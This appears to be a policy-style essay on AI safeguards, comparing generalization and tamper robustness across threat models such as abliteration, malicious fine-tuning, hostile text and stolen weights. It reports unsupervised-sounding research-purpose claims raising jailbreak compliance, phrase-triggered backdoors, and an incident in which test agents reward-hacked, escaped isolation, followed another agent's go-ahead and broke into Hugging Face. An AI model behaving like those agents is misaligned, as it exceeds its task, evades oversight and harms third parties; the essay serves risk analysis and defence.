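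The score also doesn't measure the quality of the answers. CBS News notes that the test checks only whether a model supplies the requested content, not whether anyone could use it in practice. After abliteration, a model with Russinovich's defence answers fluently but gets essential details wrong. It would therefore score as badly as a model that answered correctly. *Guardrails Under Test*, the organisation's article on its earlier pilot test, notes that abliteration can measurably reduce a model's abilities and becomes harder as models get larger, but that people have still altered Kimi K2, which has about a trillion weights.

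### Evidence of use and harm

Developers cannot see how people use these models, because the models run on users' own computers and do not need an internet connection. WXXI News describes the evidence of misuse as anecdotal. Some people claimed on social media that they had used abliterated models to make pornography, and someone in an extremist chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" model to research an attack.

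Tech Against Terrorism found one altered model that a self-described Nazi had turned into a paid chatbot. CBS News reported that the organization found no other evidence that terrorists or extremist groups had used the models.

That statement seems to refer only to altered models, because the same organisation has recorded more than 30 AI-assisted plots and attacks. *Guardrails Under Test* links these cases to at least 11 AI tools and more than 70 deaths. One case was a car bombing in New Delhi in November 2025. The National's *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (2026) quotes the organisation's finding that an engineer in the group linked to the plot had used ChatGPT and YouTube to research explosives.

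ChatGPT is a hosted service, so recorded harm is not limited to altered open models. It is unclear how much the chatbot added to what the engineer could find in videos, or whether he had to get past a refusal.

The cases on record may also under-represent altered models. Investigators can trace accounts on a hosted service, but the developer has no record of how a model is used on a private computer. Prosecutions come months or years after the conduct. The shortage of known cases is therefore only weak evidence that altered models do little harm.

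Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that the security company CrowdStrike found hackers had used DeepSeek's model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries. Such use does not prove that the hackers tampered with the model, because attackers need to remove a model's safeguards only if the original refuses, and some models refuse very few requests for help with cyberattacks.

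Many people have legitimate reasons to alter a model. Security researchers may need one that will discuss attacks, and police may want to simulate a plot. Yacine Jernite, Hugging Face's head of machine learning and society, told CBS News that people should not equate "abliterated" with "harmful". As an example, he said that Hugging Face used Chinese open-weight models to investigate an attack on its servers because advanced closed models had misclassified the investigation as an attempted break-in.

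Nous Research, an American company, retrained Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B to reduce its political censorship. Cybernews' *Americans re-educated Alibaba's AI to say things China usually censors* reports that, by the company's own figures, answers containing propaganda fell from 22% to 1% and the model kept its ability to carry out tasks. The retraining used about 53 million tokens, which the company called insignificant compared with the original pretraining. This fits the thin-change reading, although political bias and refusing to help with a crime are different behaviours and may not be equally easy to remove.

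### Assuming that tampering will succeed

OpenAI released gpt-oss, its open-weight model, in August 2025. Before the release, it assumed that attackers would defeat the safeguards and asked how dangerous the resulting model could be, rather than trying to show that the safeguards would survive.

OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes malicious fine-tuning, in which the company trained its own model to be as capable as possible in two dangerous subjects, biology and cybersecurity. For biology, it used reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating biological threats and let the model browse the web. For cybersecurity, it trained the model to write and run code in capture-the-flag challenges, which are exercises in breaking into test systems.

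OpenAI then compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with other models and found that it did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below "High", a level of dangerous capability on its own scale. If that rating was correct, the fine-tuned model was presumably below "High" too. Gpt-oss might have slightly increased what open-weight models could do in biology, but not substantially. OpenAI says these results contributed to its decision to release gpt-oss.

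Tests of tamper robustness measure how much effort it takes to reach a given level of harm. OpenAI's study instead measured the level of harm reached with a large effort. A model that lacked dangerous abilities might pass a test like OpenAI's even if anyone could remove its refusals in minutes, while a highly capable model might fail even if removing its refusals took a lot of effort.

Web browsing makes the test harder to pass. According to The Irish Times, OpenAI had removed dangerous material from the training data for gpt-oss. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models could still use information left out of their training data when someone supplied it. A test without browsing might therefore have made gpt-oss look safer than it was.

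The method has limits. OpenAI's attack may underestimate the worst case, because someone could find a better way to train the same weights years after their release. The comparison with other open models depends on what is already available, so if each of ten releases is only slightly more dangerous than the last, each can pass even though the tenth may be much more dangerous than the first. The study also covered only biology and cybersecurity, whereas some of the harms in the Financial Times tests, such as stories about child abuse, require no specialist ability.

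Other developers have begun to limit what an altered model could do. Ding and Anderson report that the Chinese companies Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber abilities of recent models before releasing them, and that Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship model. How well such a reduction survives tampering depends on whether the model lacks the ability or has only learned to refuse.

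### Hosted models and outside filters

The developer of a hosted model can add safeguards outside the model. An input classifier is a program, often a smaller language model, that checks each request before the main model answers it. An output classifier checks the reply and can stop it before it reaches the user. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, notes that Anthropic screens requests to its closed models for signs of hacking or biological weapons work and can close users' accounts.

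The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes this as defence in depth, in which developers combine training, filters and monitoring so that one failure does less damage. Suppose that an attack gets past the model's own training for a share *a* of harmful requests, and that the filters would miss a share *b* of the same requests. If the two failures are unrelated, the attack succeeds for

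a × b

of the requests. With *a* at 20% and *b* at 5%, that is 1%. If the requests that deceive the model tend to deceive the filters too, the rate can be higher, up to the smaller of the two shares, or 5%.

If the developer then releases the weights, users can run the model without the filters, and the same attack succeeds 20% of the time even if no one has tampered with the model. A hosted service's resistance to jailbreaks is therefore weak evidence of how the model would behave after release. To find out how much of that resistance comes from training, testers have to run the model with its filters off, which outsiders usually cannot do.

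It is hard to compare the generalization robustness of open and closed models because testers can reach a closed model only through its developer's service, which may include filters. CBS News reports that the two groups scored similarly on Tech Against Terrorism's test, while Enter.co reports that closed models did better on average. Any advantage for closed models could come from better safety training, filters or both.

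In the same test, users got past the models' safeguards more often simply by claiming to be safety researchers. Across all the models, users who made this claim without proof got a usable answer 16.9% of the time, compared with just under 2% for those who declared that they were terrorists. In the earlier pilot, which covered 23 open-weight and four closed models, changing the stated purpose from harm to research raised compliance from 17% to 42%. The two rounds used different models and requests, so their rates are not comparable, but compliance was higher in both when users claimed a research purpose.

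*Guardrails Under Test* attributes this to a conflict in safety training, which teaches a model both to help legitimate researchers and to refuse malicious users. An unsupported claim is not enough to distinguish the two. The developer of a hosted model can check a customer's identity by other means, but nobody can enforce such a check once users have downloaded a model.

Refusals also varied by subject. In the pilot, models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of those about operational security, planning by AI agents and autonomous operations. In the later test, some models that refused to discuss mass attacks failed on radicalisation. Enter.co gives the example of Grok, xAI's hosted chatbot, which explained how to use anonymous accounts to spread a narrative against an "enemy" group.

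These results probably overstate how well the models would resist a persistent attacker, because the pilot used single-turn questions with no jailbreaks or retries. Even then, 15% of replies opened with a warning or refusal and then supplied the content, so scoring only the first sentence would have counted them as safe.

*Guardrails Under Test* also cites a joint evaluation of Kimi K3 that UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, conducted while Moonshot was hosting the model. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step cyberattack, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American systems. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits, which are programs that take advantage of security flaws. Moonshot published the weights on 27 July 2026, eleven days after it began hosting the model. An attacker who wanted the model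 to develop exploits may have had little refusal behavior to remove.

Hosting also lets a developer respond after something goes wrong. The developer can retrain the model, adjust a filter or close an account, but cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. Customers can still tamper with a hosted model if the developer sells fine-tuning. Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) found in *Jailbreak-Tuning* that customer fine-tuning could severely weaken refusals in hosted models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

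## Which property each threat model requires

A threat model specifies who might cause harm, what they can change and what they want. The kind of robustness a developer needs depends mostly on whether anyone can change the model's weights. Generalization robustness, meaning that the safeguard holds across inputs, is enough if the weights stay fixed. If someone changes the weights, the developer also needs tamper robustness, because the safeguard has to survive the change and then still hold across the inputs the altered model receives.

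The table covers eight cases. The last column lists measures outside the safeguard itself that can make up for a lack of robustness.

| Threat model | Who might cause harm | What they can change | Property needed | What can stand in for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted chatbot with hostile users | Users who want harmful help | Their own prompts | Generalization robustness, in the worst case | Filters, identity checks, closing accounts, withdrawing the model |
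| Hosted agent reading hostile text | Whoever wrote the text | Part of what the agent reads | Generalization robustness, in the worst case | Limited permissions, review of actions, confirmation by the user |
| Hosted model that customers may fine-tune | Customers, and then their users | Training data and some settings; users change prompts | Both, though moderate tamper robustness may do | Screening of data, protective training methods, tests of the tuned copy, filters |
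| Stolen weights | The thief and anyone who gets a copy | Everything | Both, against attackers with large resources | Weight security, lack of dangerous knowledge |
| Open weights and a malicious user | Anyone | Everything | Both | Data filtering, or a decision not to release |
| Open weights adapted by an honest firm | The firm by accident, and then its users | The firm changes weights; users change prompts | Tamper robustness against honest fine-tuning, then generalization robustness | The firm's own safety training, tests and filters |
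| The developer's own further training | The developer, by accident | Weights | Tamper robustness against accidental damage, then generalization robustness | Repeated tests and safety training, return to an earlier version |
| Unfamiliar situations with no attacker | Nobody on purpose | Nothing; the situation is new | Generalization robustness | Isolation, monitoring, a quick way to stop the model |

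### Hosted chatbots

Hostile users of a hosted chatbot can change only their prompts, so tamper robustness adds no protection while the weights stay on the developer's servers. These users can keep trying prompts until one works, so the relevant measure is worst-case generalization robustness. Few developers could rely on this robustness alone, but they can also use filters, check who their customers are, and close accounts.

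They can also withdraw a model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an April 2025 update to GPT-4o. After outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. OpenAI could not have done the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month.

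The developer of a hosted model can block a jailbreak after noticing it, but a jailbreak of a downloaded model works for as long as anyone keeps a copy. An attack success rate that is acceptable for a hosted model can therefore be too high for a downloadable one.

### Agents in unfamiliar situations

An agent is a model that carries out tasks by running programs, browsing and using other tools. It can cause harm without an attacker if its safe behaviour does not extend to a situation its developer did not foresee. This happened at OpenAI in July 2026.

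OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. According to its technical report of August 2026, the agents escaped an environment meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. They were looking for ways to get a passing score, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face.

The report gives several causes. The agents tried to cheat on their tasks, a form of reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward in a way its developer did not intend. They seldom gave up, even on tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised without permission. Messages on the board then drew other agents away from their own tasks.

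At OpenAI's offices, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*) examined about 1,300 records of the agents' work. They estimate that roughly 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 joined the attack. In their written reasoning, the agents acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and unethical. The researchers relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to analyse the records, and they warn that they may have missed some of its errors.

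On the published evidence, nobody had altered the weights to remove safeguards. Wijk and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 Sol was not a "helpful-only" model, one trained to comply without refusing. They understand that the same was true of the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber activity. However, in its first statement on the incident, OpenAI (2026) said the models had "reduced cyber refusals for evaluation purposes" and did not explain how it had reduced them.

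This uncertainty matters less than it might seem, because the main safeguard that failed was the model's tendency to stay within the limits of its task, which did not carry over. The main failure was not in refusal, since the test asked for exploits and a model that refused to write them could not have taken part.

With no attacker, it might seem enough for a model to behave well on average. But suppose that one agent in 10,000 would find and use a way out of its environment. If a developer runs 20,000 agents, the chance that at least one does so is

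1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^20,000

or about 86%. In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and what one agent discovered could spread to the others. Wijk and colleagues traced the main message board to a single agent, and more than 50 others had joined within a few hours.

Average test results are also less informative for persistent agents. An agent that keeps trying new approaches for days will reach states that ordinary tests seldom cover, much as an attacker does by trying many prompts. OpenAI found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the message board. A developer of persistent agents therefore needs something close to worst-case robustness, even if every user is honest.

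Measures outside the weights can help a great deal. In a test OpenAI ran after the incident, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software that customers get. This large difference between settings supports treating the incident as a failure of generalization. It also means much of the protection would disappear if someone ran the same weights without those instructions.

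### Hostile text

An agent may read web pages, emails and files written by strangers. If one of these texts contains hidden instructions, the agent may follow them against the user's interests. The attacker does not need an account with the developer but can change only part of the input, and the user may not know about the attack. Safe behaviour here includes recognising who has the authority to give instructions, as well as refusing harmful requests.

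In the Hugging Face incident, messages from other agents, not attackers, exposed this weakness. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that objected, in its written reasoning, to running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated the message as authorisation and continued. Some agents declined to take part. But no person had tried many wordings to find the most persuasive one, so the incident probably understates what a deliberate attacker could do.

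OpenAI says it is now training models to distrust unauthorised instructions. Until such training is reliable, developers can limit the damage by giving an agent only the permissions its task requires and by checking its actions. OpenAI offers customers a system in which another model reviews actions that need special permission, then blocks risky ones or asks the user to confirm. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that this system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested.

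Tamper robustness would not help in this case, because hostile text changes the agent's activations only in the way that any input does.

### The developer's own further training

Tampering includes changes that weaken safeguards by accident, so a developer can tamper with its own model. For example, further training to make the model write better code or work for longer without help can weaken the behaviour it learned in safety training.

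Something like this may have contributed to the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI reports that cheating increased over the training runs that led to the research model. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent gained access to the original and copied it, and training rewarded the result, which made similar behaviour more likely. Attempts to probe the surrounding systems also became more common during one of the runs.

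This could mean that further training weakened a safeguard, or that the model had never learned to stay within bounds in such situations and became better at finding ways out of them. OpenAI's figures do not show which happened. Greater tamper robustness would have helped only if there was a safeguard to preserve.

A developer does not need high tamper robustness here because it controls every stage of training. It can repeat the safety training, test the model after each stage and return to an earlier version if something goes wrong. But it has to make these checks and corrections throughout development. The research model was never meant for release, so a check just before release would not have prevented the incident. OpenAI now plans to evaluate models it uses only internally and to set thresholds for stepping in during training.

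### Honest firms that adapt open weights

The clinic that fine-tuned an open-weight model on appointment letters might later put the model on its website to answer patients' questions. The model that patients use has weights w + Δ, where w is the developer's original weights and Δ is the clinic's change. The clinic therefore needs generalization robustness at w + Δ, but the developer's published jailbreak tests measure it at w.

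Suppose jailbreaks succeed 5% of the time on the developer's version and 30% of the time after the clinic's fine-tuning. The published 5% is then a poor measure of the risk to the clinic's patients. The safeguards first have to survive the clinic's well-intentioned fine-tuning and then work on whatever the public types.

This case requires less tamper robustness than a malicious user does, because the clinic is not searching for the most damaging change. Some existing defences may be good enough here even if they fail against attackers. In the survey by Hossain and colleagues, contrastive representation learning gave some protection after benign fine-tuning but none after malicious tampering.

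An honest firm can also help to protect the model. Hossain and colleagues divide defences into those applied before release, during later fine-tuning and afterwards to repair the model. They point out that a developer cannot enforce the last two kinds once the weights are public. The developer can still recommend them, and the clinic has good reason to use them. For example, the developer could publish safety examples for the clinic to mix into its training data and tests to run on the fine-tuned model.

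That depends on the firm knowing what it has downloaded. Casper and colleagues note that open-weight models often pass through many rounds of modification by different people in different countries. Any of these modifications can introduce harmful behaviour, perhaps hidden until a particular phrase appears, and it can be hard to tell afterwards who was responsible. Researchers have developed ways to infer a model's ancestry from its weights, but mapping all the models on Hugging Face with current methods would take millions of pairwise comparisons. These methods also don't yet handle models made by merging several others.

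### Customers who fine-tune a hosted model

When a provider sells fine-tuning, customers supply the training data and choose some settings, but the provider carries out the training and keeps the weights. This limits which changes a customer can make. If S is the set of changes that the service can produce, the relevant measure is

T_S(w) = the least c(Δ), for Δ in S, that meets the conditions for successful tampering

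Since S leaves out many possible changes, T_S can never be lower than T, the cost to someone who holds the weights. For example, abliterating a downloaded model may cost less than $5, but a customer without the weights cannot do it. A provider can therefore tolerate a model that would be cheap to tamper with if released, as long as the service does not allow an attack that is almost as cheap.

Providers can try to prevent that by screening the data, but a malicious customer can disguise it. Hossain and colleagues describe attacks that mix a small share of harmful examples into ordinary ones or teach the model a behaviour that appears only after a hidden signal. Murphy and colleagues weakened the refusals of hosted models from three companies, which suggests that at least some providers' controls were too weak.

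Besides screening, a provider can use training methods that limit how much the first words of the model's responses change, add its own safety examples, test the tuned copy before the customer can use it, and filter the copy's output. If a customer still gets past these defenses, the damage is easier to contain than with open weights, since the provider can delete the altered copy and nobody else can download it.

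### Malicious users who have the weights

Someone with the weights can use either kind of attack and will usually choose the cheaper one. Let j be the average cost of getting one harmful answer through a jailbreak, and let n be the number of answers that the attacker wants. Tampering costs T once, whatever n is, so the attacker pays at most

min(n × j, T)

If jailbreaks cost $2 per answer (j) and tampering costs $500 once (T), jailbreaks are cheaper for fewer than 250 answers and tampering is cheaper for more. An attacker who wants 1,000 answers pays $500, and would still pay $500 if jailbreaks were ten times more expensive. Raising T to $50,000 instead increases the attacker's cost only to $2,000, because the attacker can go back to jailbreaks. The developer has to improve both properties because the weaker one limits the protection.

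The formula gives an upper limit because an attacker can also combine the two methods. Wei and colleagues had to remove fewer weights when they also used adversarial text, and none of O'Brien and colleagues' defences withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text. T also falls almost to zero for everyone else once one person publishes an altered copy. An attacker who holds the weights can jailbreak the model more easily too, because they can switch off the filters and have no account that can be banned.

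Harm is better documented for image generators than for language models. Casper and colleagues cite findings that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for producing synthetic child sexual abuse material.

The main alternatives to robustness in this case are to make sure that the model lacks the dangerous knowledge, or not to release it.

### Stolen weights

Someone who steals a model's weights can do everything that a malicious user of open weights can. The main difference is that a person able to steal weights from a leading developer probably has considerable skill and money, and could easily afford a few thousand steps of fine-tuning. Tamper robustness is therefore likely to be least useful against the people most able to steal a model, unless removing the safeguard costs nearly as much as training a new model.

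A developer that relies on hosting to keep a model safe depends mainly on weight security, because a model with low tamper robustness becomes as exposed as an open-weight one as soon as its weights leak. The weights have to be secure against the developer's own agents as well as outside intruders. OpenAI reports that its own agents gained full administrator access to one of its research clusters in July 2026. Afterwards, OpenAI encrypted the research model and restricted access to it.

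### One model in several settings

The circuit-broken model in Che and colleagues' survey shows how much the setting matters. Its accuracy on WMDP-Bio was 0.28 after the best input attack and 0.66 after the best tampering attack. Guessing scores 0.25, and the original model scored 0.70 without an attack. The share of the original model's above-chance accuracy that each attack recovered was

(0.28 − 0.25) / (0.70 − 0.25) ≈ 7% for the input attack

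(0.66 − 0.25) / (0.70 − 0.25) ≈ 91% for tampering

A developer might reasonably host this model, since the tested prompts recovered almost none of the suppressed knowledge. The developer should still keep filters and monitoring in place, because the second figure shows that the knowledge remains in the weights, where an untested prompt might reach it.

If the developer released the weights, anyone willing to fine-tune the model could recover most of what the defence had suppressed. For them, releasing this model would be much the same as releasing the original. That would be acceptable only if the original were safe enough to release, in which case the developer would not be relying on the defence.

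Circuit breaking is also a poor fit for a fine-tuning service. In O'Brien and colleagues' experiments, training on unrelated Wikipedia articles quickly undid it, so customers might accidentally restore the suppressed knowledge. Screening for harmful data would not prevent this, because the data would be harmless. The provider would have to test each tuned copy and repair it if necessary.

### The cost to a developer's own corrections

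A defence that makes weights harder to change can also obstruct the developer. Models often need correction after their main training because they refuse too much, give outdated advice or have learned a dangerous behaviour. If a defence makes all fine-tuning a hundred times slower, a correction that used to take 500 steps takes 50,000. SpecDef would obstruct the developer even more, because it blocks ordinary fine-tuning altogether.

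A selective defence, which resists harmful training but allows the rest, would be less of an obstacle. However, the developer has to decide in advance which changes count as harmful. If that judgement is wrong, the defence will make the mistake hard to correct. For example, a developer might teach a model to refuse every question about poisons, make that refusal hard to remove, and then find that emergency doctors need answers.

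The usual reply is that a model on secure servers may not need tamper robustness. Its developer can leave the weights easy to change, correct them when necessary, and focus on generalization robustness and security. For an open release, the developer can keep a private, unprotected version, make corrections there, and reapply the defence before each release.

This largely answers the objection for the developer, though the developer must repeat the defence and guard the private version against theft. It does not help honest firms that download the protected model and need to correct it themselves. It also does not resolve a conflict in the developer's own training, where a safeguard should survive accidental damage but allow deliberate correction. Repeated testing is probably a better solution there than a defence that resists both.

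### What open release should require

Researchers disagree about how much to expect from tamper resistance. Casper and colleagues want more work on it, arguing that imperfect methods can reduce risk when developers use several together. They suggest applying defences for longer or during pretraining, and training against a wider range of attacks, since existing defences train against only a narrow class. The forum post *Investing in Robust Safety Mechanisms is critical for reducing Systemic Risks* also favours investing in tamper resistance.

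The same paper by Casper and colleagues contains much of the case against relying on tamper robustness. People who propose defences often report resistance to thousands of examples of harmful fine-tuning, but in other researchers' tests, the best defences last only several hundred steps. Even a model that withstands thousands of steps may delay an attacker by only minutes and cost them tens of dollars. Companies also have limited incentives to develop such defences. Rosati and colleagues' theorems also support the case against relying on tamper robustness.

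Data filtering avoids this problem by leaving less for an attacker to recover. Like O'Brien and colleagues, Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works better for scientific knowledge than for tendencies such as toxicity. They add that it has not produced durable safeguards for some niche scientific topics. The results also depend on how developers filter the data, and one version was ineffective when OpenAI's researchers applied it to gpt-oss. It is still unclear whether filtering can separate knowledge of offensive hacking from the knowledge needed to defend computers.

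Search tools may weaken filtering further, because a model can look up what it never learned. But human experts search more effectively than novices, so a model that knows nothing about a subject might also search badly. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

Another approach is to make the decision to release the main safeguard. A developer would first measure what an altered version of its model could do, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss, and publish the weights only if the result was acceptable. Casper and colleagues argue that assessing the risks of any open-weight model requires testing it under tampering. They also recommend widening access in stages, so that the developer can observe misuse while it can still change its plans.

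A fine-tuning service could be one such stage. The developer would then usually not want to restrict the training data, because it would be trying to see how people misuse the model when nothing stops them. If the same company sells fine-tuning as a permanent product, it should restrict the data.

Some proposals would release a model only in part or in a restricted form. A developer could publish most of a model's layers and keep the rest on its servers, but attackers can easily reconstruct small hidden portions, and sending data back and forth slows the model down. A developer could also encrypt a model so that people can't run it without the developer's cooperation, but this is currently practical only for models with tens of millions of weights, far smaller than those that cause concern.

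Keeping weights closed and secure gives the developer the most control, but it has drawbacks that the other approaches avoid. For example, the release of DeepSeek's R1 let independent researchers do safety research on a model close to the most capable of its time. Casper and colleagues argue that some models might enable serious misuse if released openly, while others might hold back science or concentrate power if kept closed. They favour a mixture of open and closed development and do not propose a fixed threshold for release.

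Developers have published little to help outsiders judge their releases. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for ten widely downloaded open-weight model families released in 2025, each from a different organisation. Six mentioned selecting training data for safety, although some of these referred to later stages of training rather than pretraining. Only gpt-oss came with results from tampering tests. None mentioned tamper-resistant training or staged release, though developers may have used either without reporting it.

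If a fully altered model would add little to what people can already do, the developer can release it without strong tamper resistance. If an altered model would be seriously dangerous, current tamper resistance is too weak to justify release by itself, and the developer should base the decision on whether the model really lacks the dangerous ability. Tamper resistance is most useful between these extremes, where making tampering moderately harder might deter casual misuse or keep an honest firm from accidentally weakening the model's safety training when it fine-tunes the model.
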